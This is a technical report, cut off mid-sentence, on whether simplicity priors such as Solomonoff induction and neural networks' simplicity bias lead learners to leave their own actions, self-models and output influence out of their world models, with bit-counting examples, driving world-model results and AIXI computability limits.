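# Simplicity priors and whether learners leave themselves out of their world models

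## What would it mean for a learner to leave itself out of its world model?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what a system will observe next, usually given a possible action. Robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars use world models to compare actions before taking one. A learner is any system that fits a predictive model to data, whether or not it also acts. The learner is part of the world it learns about. Any actions it takes change what happens, it runs on physical hardware, and people may react to its predictions. A model can leave out some or all of these facts and still fit the data well. Many learners also favour short explanations, and research in both the theory of induction and machine learning bears on whether that preference causes the omission.

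For example, engineers can train a video model on recordings of a skilled driver. Given some footage, the model generates a realistic continuation in which the road bends right and the view turns with it. An engineer then gives the model the same footage with a command to steer left. If the generated view still turns right, the model has learned the road and the driver's habits but not what the steering wheel does.

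*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) documents a failure of this kind. For each of 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision, two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, received the camera image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually drove. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Most often the crash disappeared because the generated car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing or stopping in time.

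### The loop between an agent and its environment

Theories of learning agents usually start from a loop. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, often with a reward. Each observation may depend on everything that came before it, including the latest action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the training data, which in the driving case is the human driver's. The world model covers the environment's half of the loop by predicting the next observation from the history and an action.

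### Three things a model can leave out

An *action effect* is the difference that an agent's action makes to what happens next. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe how a model can lose it. A model that has the action effect approximates T(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next observation s′ given the current observation s and the action a. A model without it approximates an average:

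T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s. The average describes what usually happens next when that driver is driving. In situations where the driver nearly always takes the same action, the average is close to the effect of that action, so the two models score almost equally well on the recordings.

A *self-model* is a learner's representation of itself as a thing in the world that produces its own actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, explains the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. Because he does not exist inside the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is made of the same material as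 the rest of it, and her own decisions are facts about that world. The survey calls agents like Alexei "dualistic", and its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent.

In practice, engineers mostly take Alexei's side. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that control theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward) keep the controller out of the probabilistic model. An action determines which distribution over outcomes applies, but nothing in the model generates the action. A warehouse robot with such a model may correctly predict the result of every wheel command. But the model does not include the onboard computer that issues the commands, so it never predicts that the commands will stop.

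*Output influence* is the effect of a learner's predictions or text on the events and people they concern. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam on a bridge, and enough drivers switch to the tunnel that the jam never forms. If the service's model treats traffic as unaffected by the forecast, it leaves out output influence.

A model can have one of these and lack the others. The warehouse robot models the effects of its actions but has no self-model. A chatbot may correctly state which company trained it, which is a partial self-model, yet forecast an election without accounting for the voters who will read the forecast. The traffic service could add "published forecast" as an ordinary variable and learn from past data how drivers respond. It would then predict its own influence without representing where the forecasts come from.

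"Agent-shaped hole" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for the gap left when a model fits everything except the agent. Researchers have named particular versions of this gap. *Embedded Agency* describes "dualistic" agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes "decoupled" agents, and Nam and colleagues describe "action-ignorant" models.

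### Seeing an action and setting it

Recordings show which actions an agent took, but planning requires knowing what would follow if the agent took a given action now. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with someone who must replace the expert operator of a production plant after watching for a long time. The watcher records the expert's actions and the plant's performance, but cannot read some of the dials that the expert consulted. A good result might come from the action, or it might come from a confounder, which is a common cause of both the action and the result, such as a plant condition shown on one of those dials.

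An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside and cuts X off from its usual causes. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y after observing that X equals x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after setting X to x. Galles and Pearl give the example of a lawn sprinkler. Someone who sees that it is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season from doing so.

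Ortega and colleagues quantify the difference with an example involving two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner watches many rounds without the expert's knowledge, and then has to choose a box itself. A stands for the box opened.

| | Chance that the prize is in box 1 | Chance of a prize on opening box 1 |
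|---|---|---|
| The learner sees the expert open box 1 | 1 | P(prize given A = 1) = 1 |
| The learner opens box 1 itself | 1/2 | P(prize given do(A = 1)) = 1/2 |

Both rows assume that choosing the box with the prize yields the prize. They differ in the probabilities they give the two possible arrangements. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, so it changes those probabilities, whereas the learner's own blind choice leaves them at one half each. The difference is starker when a hidden cause sets both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Observing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 unchanged. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this result.

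Seeing an action and setting it sometimes lead to the same prediction. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on world models for robot manipulation, states that they do if the history available to the model contains every input to the behaviour policy. A driving model meets this condition if its cameras capture everything the driver reacted to, but not if the driver also used a mirror that no camera covers.

Many driving models take a whole future path as input. The gap between observing a whole sequence of actions and setting it can then return, because a path that slows down is evidence that something ahead made the driver brake. *Directed Information* (2026) gives the average size of this gap as the information that flows from earlier outcomes into later actions. This gap would be zero for an agent that picked its actions by coin flip.

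Even without hidden causes, recordings have another limitation. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) observe in *BranchDrive* that a driving log holds only one action for each situation and the one future that followed. If the driver never turned left at a certain bend, no recording shows the result of a left turn there, so two models can make the same predictions for every recorded frame but different predictions for that turn.

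Predicting what an action would do also differs from reconstructing what it would have done on a particular recorded drive. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the reconstruction should also use what happened next in the recording, such as how the other cars moved. Ordinary action-conditioned prediction does not use this information. A model can therefore capture an action's effect and still fail to simulate past episodes accurately.

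### Measuring simplicity by program length

Occam's razor is commonly stated as the rule to keep the simplest theory that fits the observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a man who passes houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4, although a numbering based on the primes would make it 5. The treatise endorses the razor but calls it too vague for formal use, because "simplest" needs a definition. Machine learning has definitions for particular problems, such as a penalty on complicated polynomials in curve fitting, but a general theory of induction needs a measure that applies to any hypothesis.

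Algorithmic information theory measures an object's simplicity using programs that output it. Each such program is a description of the object, and its description length is the number of bits it contains. The object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of its shortest description on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a million bits because no much shorter program reproduces it. Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. That constant matters little for long runs of data, but it can reverse the order of two hypotheses whose lengths differ by a few bits.

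A simplicity prior is a rule that gives hypotheses more initial weight the shorter their description. Ray Solomonoff's version, from the 1960s, gives a program of length l the weight 2^(−l). This is the chance that l flips of a fair coin spell out that program. The weight of a string of observations x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets out the definition in full. "Minimal" means that no shorter opening segment of p already produces x, which prevents double counting. The function M is the universal prior, and prediction with it is Solomonoff induction.

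Prediction works by eliminating programs whose output contradicts the observations x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1. Eliminated programs contribute nothing to M(x0) or M(x1), and the rest keep their relative weights. A 30-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 40-bit program and keeps that advantage until the output of one of them disagrees with the data. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because no general method determines whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will.

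Solomonoff induction is therefore an ideal, but trained neural networks have a formal link to it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from the known result that a sufficiently flexible network, trained perfectly to predict sequences from many sources, makes the same predictions as a weighted mixture of those sources. Each source's initial weight is its frequency in training. If those frequencies fall off as 2^(−K), the mixture is Solomonoff's.

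### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Solomonoff proved a first error estimate fourteen years after proposing the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Take the difference at each step between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over the whole infinite future. The expected total is finite, and the complexity of the true source limits it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound for a source P that a program of k bits computes:

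E[ Σₙ ( P(0 | ω₁…ωₙ₋₁) − M(0 | ω₁…ωₙ₋₁) )² ] ≤ k · ln √2 + O(1)

The symbols ω₁…ωₙ₋₁ stand for the bits seen so far, E for the average over sequences that P generates, and O(1) for a constant that does not depend on P. Since ln √2 is about 0.35, a source with a 1,000-bit program gives a total of at most about 347, plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the prediction is then expected to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 of infinitely many steps. For a source that always produces the same computable sequence, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the total number of wrong guesses to about 1.4 times the program's length in bits.

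The guarantee applies only when the data come from a computable source, meaning one whose probabilities some program can calculate. The learner's hypotheses then include the process that generates the data, a property known as a grain of truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Solomonoff induction may also converge on some incomputable sources, but the general bound does not cover them. Solomonoff induction is itself incomputable, so a world that contains a Solomonoff learner and reacts to its predictions may not be a computable source.

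The bound also applies only to error averaged over sequences that the source produces. If the source is a careful driver on real roads, the bound doesn't limit the error for a turn that the driver never makes.

The quantity k also measures a program for everything in the data. If actions and observations alternate in one stream, the program has to generate the actions as well as the environment's responses. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss the parallel case of a stream that alternates inputs and labels. A short program may be enough to tell black-and-white films from colour ones, but any realistic source of films is very complex, so the ordinary bound is large.

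They prove a replacement guarantee for deterministic rules with limited running time. If each label error is raised to any fixed power above 1, the sum is finite, with a bound that is polynomial in the length of the rule's program, however complex the inputs are. The plain sum of the errors can grow without limit, though slowly. It stays bounded under a variant of the prior that takes the inputs as given instead of predicting them. When the learner is an agent, the inputs are its own actions, so the guarantee is better when its model doesn't predict which actions it will choose.

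Approximation weakens the guarantee. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected total log loss (the penalty for giving low probability to what happened) exceeds the ideal by η bits. The extra squared error is only of order η when averaged over environments by their prior weight, but it can reach the order of η · 2^K in a single environment of complexity K. So a trained network can predict very well overall and still predict badly in environments that take a long program to describe.

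### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis under test is that a simplicity prior causes learners to systematically underrepresent themselves. The reasoning is that describing the learner takes extra bits, each of which halves a model's starting weight, and a model without the learner may fit the available data nearly as well.

A world model underrepresents the learner if it gives the learner's actions, physical existence or outputs a smaller role than they really have. The error is systematic if it runs in the same direction across different tasks and kinds of learner. The hardest claim to establish is that a preference for simplicity causes the error. This requires that weakening the preference, while keeping the training data the same, would give the learner a larger role in the model.

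Learners that include themselves in their world models would count against the hypothesis. *Orbis 2* (2026) describes a driving world model that responds to changes in steering. It generated a gentler turn than the recorded one when the turning rate was halved, and a sharper turn when the rate was multiplied by 1.5. This one illustrated scene shows that a model trained on driving video can still capture the effect of steering, though not how often it does so.

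Evidence that the omission has another cause would also count against the claim that a simplicity prior produces it. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model with and without simulator clips, some of which used randomly chosen steering and speed. On real recordings from a dataset outside the training data, the mismatch between the requested and generated paths was 1.18 without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them. Adding data produced this improvement without changing any preference for simplicity. A simplicity prior could still contribute, because when several models fit the recordings, something other than the data has to select among them. An experiment that varied only the prior would separate the two explanations.

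Overrepresentation would directly contradict the hypothesis. In the puzzle of the boxes, a learner that treats its own blind choice as if the expert had made it becomes certain of finding the prize, and so attributes information to its action that the action does not carry. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that use a joint model to predict both their actions and their observations. They prove that a Solomonoff simplicity prior over such models always makes the agent's policy and its environment statistically dependent, because a world whose inhabitants resemble the agent has a shorter description than one whose inhabitants do not.

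## Does preferring short descriptions favour leaving the learner out?

A simplicity prior favours leaving an action out of a world model under some conditions and including it under others. In a small example, we can count the bits needed to describe the model with and without the action. The calculation is original to this report and covers only the effects of actions.

An agent controls a lamp. At each step it sends the command "on" or "off", which sets the lamp's next state. The agent usually sends the command that matches the lamp's current state, so a lamp that is on usually stays on. With probability e, the agent sends the opposite command.

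Two models predict the lamp's next state. The first ignores the command and gives probability 1 − e to the lamp staying as it is. The second reads the command and is always right. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the model gave probability p, so the first model costs on average

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per step. The second model costs nothing per step, but suppose that its program is k bits longer because it has to describe what the command does. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, ranks models by the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. By this measure the second model is better once n × H(e) exceeds k, where n is the number of steps.

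| Chance of departing from the habit (e) | Cost of ignoring the command, in bits per step | Steps needed if k = 20 | Steps needed if k = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1,754 | 10,520 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 248 | 1,486 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 43 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 121 |

With k = 20, the simplicity prior favours the first model by about a million to one. At e = 0.01, a hundred steps with a single departure reduce that to just under 4,000 to one. Most of this evidence comes from the departure, which provides 6.6 bits, while each step that follows the habit provides about 0.014. A few departures therefore help much more than longer recordings of habitual behaviour. This is consistent with the improvement Yang and colleagues got by adding clips with randomly chosen steering.

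If the agent never departs from its habit, both models fit every recording perfectly, so the shorter one is always favoured. But the shorter model is wrong whenever someone sends the opposite command. Exploration that fades too quickly has a similar result. If the chance of a departure at step t is 1/t², the expected evidence over an infinite future totals less than 4 bits, too little to make up a 20-bit difference.

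When the agent departs from its habit in one place, this also affects what the learner infers about other places. Suppose the agent controls lamps in ten rooms and departs from its habit only in the first. A model in which commands work in the first room and do nothing elsewhere needs both rules, plus bits to specify which room is different. A model in which commands work everywhere is shorter. Here the simplicity prior favours a model in which commands work even in rooms where the recordings contain no evidence that they do, which is the opposite of leaving the learner out.

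### When including the action makes the description shorter

The figure of 20 bits was an assumption. In general,

k = L(effect of the action) − L(effect and policy combined)

where L is the length of the shortest program for each rule. The second term contains the policy because a model that ignores the action still has to predict the outcome, and the outcome depends on what the agent does. For the lamp, the combined rule is "no change", which is about as short as a rule can be, so k is positive.

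Suppose instead that the agent follows an arbitrary weekly timetable, with a separate on-or-off choice for each of the week's 168 hours. The rule that the lamp copies the command is unchanged, and might take 30 bits. A model that ignores the command has to contain the timetable, which takes about 168 bits, so k is about −138. Before any data arrive, the simplicity prior already favours including the action, even if the agent never departs from the timetable. A model that ignores the command could learn the timetable from the data instead, but it would then lose about one bit in each hour of the first week, or about 168 bits in total.

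The combined rule can also be much simpler than either of its parts. A thermostat adjusts a heater to cancel changes in the weather. The physics of the room and a good controller each take many bits to describe, but together they keep the temperature at 20 degrees. A skilled driver keeps the car in its lane on roads with varied curves and cambers. In both cases k is large and positive. Skilled controllers also tend to be consistent, which keeps e small. The argument that a preference for simplicity causes omission is therefore strongest for recordings of competent, predictable agents, and weakest for agents with complicated policies and simple controls.

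### Two causal stories of equal length

So far the models have encoded only the lamp, with the commands supplied for free. A learner with a joint model has to encode the commands too. Take the agent that never departs from its timetable. Two programs reproduce the full record:

- The timetable sets the command, and the command sets the lamp.
- The timetable sets the command, and the timetable also sets the lamp directly.

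Each program contains the timetable once and a short instruction for each of the two variables. Their lengths differ by at most a small constant, and neither needs extra bits at each step, so no amount of further data separates them. They do predict different results from interventions. If someone sends "off" at an hour when the timetable has "on", the lamp goes off under the first program but stays on under the second. The second program reuses the agent's policy inside the environment, and Meulemans and colleagues' proof concerns this kind of dependence.

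Departures from the timetable help less here than before. They rule out the second story as it stands, because the lamp follows the departures too, but they don't rule out a third, in which a hidden cause produces each departure and sends it separately to the command and the lamp. Like the first story, the third needs to encode each departure only once, so it also takes H(e) bits per step, and the two description lengths differ only by a constant.

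A general theorem lies behind the tie. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, state it for two strings x and y, with x* and y* as their shortest programs:

K(x) + K(y | x*) = K(y) + K(x | y*)

up to an additive constant. Describing the cause first and then the effect takes as many bits as the reverse order. Compression of the data alone can therefore narrow the causal structure down only to a set of alternatives that imply the same statistical dependencies.

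Choosing within that set requires a further assumption. Marx and Vreeken use one that Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) proposed in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*: the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect contains no information about how the cause is distributed. Altitude and temperature illustrate the idea. The rule by which temperature falls with altitude is the same whichever cities are in the sample, while a rule for inferring altitude from temperature depends on the sample. If X causes Y, this assumption implies

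K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

up to a constant. The comparison is now between the lengths of the distributions, and the data no longer enter into it. Marx and Vreeken prove that the practical method of adding model length and data length gives the same answer on average. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) applies the same assumption.

The inequality does not help with the lamp example, because a copying rule is equally short in both directions, which makes the two sides equal. Time order rules out the lamp as the cause of the command, but it does not rule out a hidden common cause, and Marx and Vreeken assume there is none. A learner that knows it chose the command at random could rule one out, but that knowledge is not in the record.

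### How the description language changes the count

Every value of k above depends on the language of the programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. The first function belongs to a family of 361 straight lines and the second to a family of 361 cubics, so each takes only about 8.5 bits to specify in a language built around its family.

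Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, because some code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever that prior favours. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that one hypothesis can be short under one code and very long under another. In the lamp example, a language with a built-in instruction for "obey the command" could make k negative, while one with a built-in "no change" instruction would make it larger.

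As with K, switching between two universal computers changes k by only a bounded number of bits. A shift of 100 bits moves the crossover at e = 0.01 from 248 steps to 1,486. The same model still wins eventually, as long as departures keep occurring. If they never occur, and the choice of computer can change the sign of k, that choice permanently determines which model wins.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring program length relative to everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. For an AI program with a command line, this could include its stored files and anything it can download with a short command. They prove a limit on how much any other predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from this vantage point. Up to a constant, the margin is at most the amount of information about the data that is in the other predictor's code but not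 in the vantage point. Like Solomonoff's error bound, this limit does not rule out wrong answers about commands that nobody sent.

A network already trained on dashcam footage has learned a lot about how people drive. Relative to that network, "the driver carries on as usual" is a short description, which shortens a model that ignores the steering. But the network has also learned from the same footage how cars move, which shortens a model that includes the steering. Earlier training can therefore raise or lower k.

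### Do neural networks have a simplicity prior?

Neural networks do not search through a list of programs, so researchers had to find another way to define their prior. The usual method is to set a network's weights at random many times and record how often each input-output function appears. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that simple functions appear far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f has an upper limit of roughly

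P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. This has the same exponential form as Solomonoff's prior, although a simple function may fall well below the limit.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of networks' bias towards simple functions, because a correlation between simplicity and good performance could have another cause. The researchers trained networks to learn functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, using 64 of the 128 possible input combinations for training and the other 64 for testing. With one type of artificial neuron, widening the spread of the random initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the weaker preference made considerably more errors when the target function was simple,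 but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

The experiment changed the prior while keeping the data and architecture the same, as a test of the omission hypothesis must. For three targets, each network was trained from 1,000 random starts. The function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically found functions that were too complex. A preference for simplicity can therefore cause a network to miss real structure. The experiment does not show whether it can also cause a network to miss the effects of actions, since none of the inputs was an action.

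Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce error. Mingard and colleagues report that it arrives at each function about as often as random sampling of weights would if only the networks that fit the data were kept.

More recent work connects training to program length itself. Engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in a version that applies the same layer repeatedly and can therefore run any program. If θ stands for the weights and δ for the spacing between the values they can take, the smallest network that computes f satisfies

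min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. The left-hand side is a measure of the total size of the weights. With a suitable amount of weight decay, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the single most probable function under a prior proportional to 2^(−K).

Musat's theorem applies only to the best possible solution, which training may not find. Musat also looked at random weights in very wide networks of this type and did not recover the universal prior. When the weights were drawn independently, the networks either almost never had small weights or almost never produced any output. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the evidence that networks favour short programs in general as preliminary. There is good evidence that small networks are biased towards simple functions, but weaker evidence for any bias as broad as Solomonoff's prior.

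### When networks keep the simpler feature

A network with a simplicity bias may ignore a useful input because an easier one is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test this. In one, a single straight cut on the first coordinate separated the two classes perfectly. Each of the other coordinates did too, but only with several cuts, because the classes alternated in bands. Trained networks relied entirely on the first coordinate. Scrambling all the others, even when there were 249 of them, did not change the classifications. This matches the case of e = 0, in which several models fit perfectly and the choice among them depends only on simplicity.

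In a second dataset, the researchers added noise to the simple coordinate, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each banded coordinate still allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% on new data and still ignored the banded coordinates. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the same networks scored 100%, so the networks could learn the complex rule from that amount of data.

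This may not contradict the bit-counting argument, in which a more accurate model eventually wins, because the outcome depends on the amount of data. In the noisy dataset, the simple coordinate gave no information about the class of one example in ten, so encoding the classes with it takes about 0.1 bits per example, compared with 1 bit for guessing. An ideal compressor might therefore need ten times as many examples to prefer the complex rule over the simple one as it would to learn the complex rule with no simple one available. Shah and colleagues show that they had enough data to learn the complex rule alone, but this doesn't establish that they had enough for it to displace the simple one. Their networks also scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, well above what the simple coordinate allows. The networks had evidently memorised many of the noisy examples, which left little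 training error for the complex rule to remove.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such experiments used partly artificial data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. They give such a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the trade-off between model length and data length. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape was a more complex and usually better one. The researchers estimated how many bits it takes to learn each clue and how many bits each clue saves per example. They used these estimates to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch from one clue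 to the other. Across all their settings, including those with a third clue, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas in the theory the switch is sudden.

This is the best available evidence that trained networks behave like the two lamp models, with a fixed penalty that enough data can outweigh. The agreement depends on how the researchers measured the penalty. They used prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each label before training on it, and the penalty for a rule is the extra log loss that builds up until the learner has mastered it. A simple rule is therefore one that the learner picks up quickly. This means the penalty k depends on the learner, and is lower for an architecture that makes the effect of steering easy to learn.

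More data sometimes moved the networks away from the true cause. In other runs, Marty and colleagues added a watermark that was hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The networks relied on the shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermark when they had more. Extra recordings can similarly reinforce a mistake about actions. In the puzzle of the two boxes, treating the expert's choice as a sure sign of the prize correctly predicts every recorded round, so further rounds only add support for that model.

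*Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other work from the same year found a simplicity bias in transformers so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets the models failed to learn from. The tasks were small logical functions, so the finding shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

### Language models and compression

Training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text. The higher the probability a model gives to the next piece of text, the shorter the code it provides for it, and the log loss that training reduces is the length of that code. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the language model Chinchilla 70B as a compressor. Although its training data were mainly text, it reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 58.5%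 for PNG, a specialised image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, a specialised audio format.

These percentages count the data but not the model's 70 billion weights, so good compression in this sense does not imply a preference for short models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) observes that large networks seem to violate the MDL principle if one adds up the bits in their weights. It proves that better measures of description length, optimal up to a constant, exist for transformers. Prequential coding also avoids the difficulty. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, it does not require transmitting the model, so the code contains no explicit penalty for a complicated one. A rule that is slow to learn still adds to the total code length.

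Transformers can also favour simple explanations of the text in a prompt, without changing their weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on tasks of several levels of complexity identified the simplest level sufficient for the examples in the prompt. The training tasks were already organised into these levels, so the result does not show that transformers would do this regardless of their training.

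A language model trained on transcripts of agents has to predict the actions as well as the results, like the joint model and unlike the model that is given the commands as input. If the agents in the transcripts never depart from their policies, treating the actions as causes gives the same log loss as treating them as by-products, so the model cannot learn which is right by reducing that loss further.

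## Can a Solomonoff learner represent itself?

A learner with a joint model has to explain its own commands as well as the lamp. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, doesn't have to, because each of its hypotheses receives the agent's actions as input and predicts only the observations and rewards that follow. A hypothesis therefore needs no bits to describe the agent's policy, but it also doesn't have to describe the process that chooses the actions.

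### How AIXI works

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which contains an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis is a program that reads the actions so far and outputs percepts, possibly with some randomness. The expression

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

stands for the probability that the environment ν returns those percepts if the agent takes those actions. As Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*, ν is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Nothing in it gives the probability of an action.

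Researchers call ν a chronological semimeasure. It is chronological because a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. It is a semimeasure because the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program outputs nothing more. AIXI's hypotheses are all the chronological semimeasures that are lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approach each of their probabilities from below with ever higher estimates. AIXI predicts with their mixture:

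ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The initial weight w(ν) is usually 2^(−K(ν)), as in Solomonoff induction. After t steps, each hypothesis's weight is proportional to its term in the sum. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts well, and actions alone never change its weight.

To choose an action, AIXI plans ahead to a final step m:

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

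The calculation works backward from step m to the present. At each step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward for every possible history up to that point. Each sum averages over what the environment might return. Each "max" stands for a future decision and always picks the best action, so the formula never averages over what the agent might do.

The interface treats every action as an intervention, which gives the right answer in the puzzle of the two boxes.

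The favoured hypothesis may still ignore the action it receives as input. For example, "the lamp stays as it is" is a valid environment. Suppose the lamp is off, each step with the lamp on gives a reward of 1, and each "on" command reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose also that the only alternative hypothesis is "the lamp copies the command", which takes 20 more bits. The odds against copying are then about a million to one. A failed attempt loses 0.1, while a success gains 0.9 at every remaining step, so trying the command raises expected reward only if more than about 116,500 steps remain. With fewer steps left, AIXI never sends "on" and never finds out that it works. In this case the simplicity prior causes the agent to miss an effect of its action, because with equal initial weights the command would be worth trying at once.

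### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI exactly

The interface is one reason AIXI has no full self-model. The other is that AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

Leike and Hutter measured how hard AIXI is to compute, using a ranking of incomputable problems called the arithmetical hierarchy. A problem is computable if some program prints the answer and stops. It is limit computable if some program prints a series of guesses that eventually settles on the answer, although nobody can tell when. Levels above that require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program ever halts. The results below are for AIXI with an infinite future and discounted rewards.

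| Definition of expected reward | Choosing the best action exactly | Choosing an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| Recursive | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |

The negative results hold for particular choices of universal computer. Part of the difficulty is that no general method can determine whether two actions have exactly the same expected reward. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts any action whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The rest of the difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of expected reward, which conditions on the agent surviving forever. A recursive definition, which calculates the value one step at a time, removes that condition.

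Even the easiest version of AIXI is incomputable, which excludes it from AIXI's own hypotheses. A hypothesis that reproduced AIXI's choices would have to produce estimates that rise toward a probability of 1 for the chosen action. Once the estimate for one action passed one half, that action would have to be AIXI's choice, so the choice would be computable, which is a contradiction.

Redesigning the learner within ordinary computation would not close the gap, because no computable learner can succeed on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a short program can run it and always output the bit to which it assigns lower probability. The result is a computable sequence on which the predictor fails forever.

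The gap matters less than it first appears to, because the interface supplies AIXI's own actions, so its hypotheses don't have to predict them. A lamp that copies commands is a very simple environment even if an incomputable agent sends them. The gap becomes a problem when a hypothesis has to generate such decisions itself, for example because the environment contains a second AIXI. Some hypotheses contain a limited version of AIXI that stops after a fixed number of guesses, and these may predict the second AIXI correctly much of the time, but none of them is right on every possible history.

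Computable versions have the same problem. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Running all of them takes about t · 2^l steps per action, so AIXItl is too slow to be among the programs it considers. Soares (2015) concludes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that a similarly limited Solomonoff learner "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Any environment that computes the learner must run longer than the learner's limit allows.

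### Self-reference is cheap

It is tempting to blame these limits on self-reference, as if no program could contain a description of itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem rules that explanation out. For any computable procedure f that takes a program and an input x, there is a program p such that

p(x) = f(p, x)

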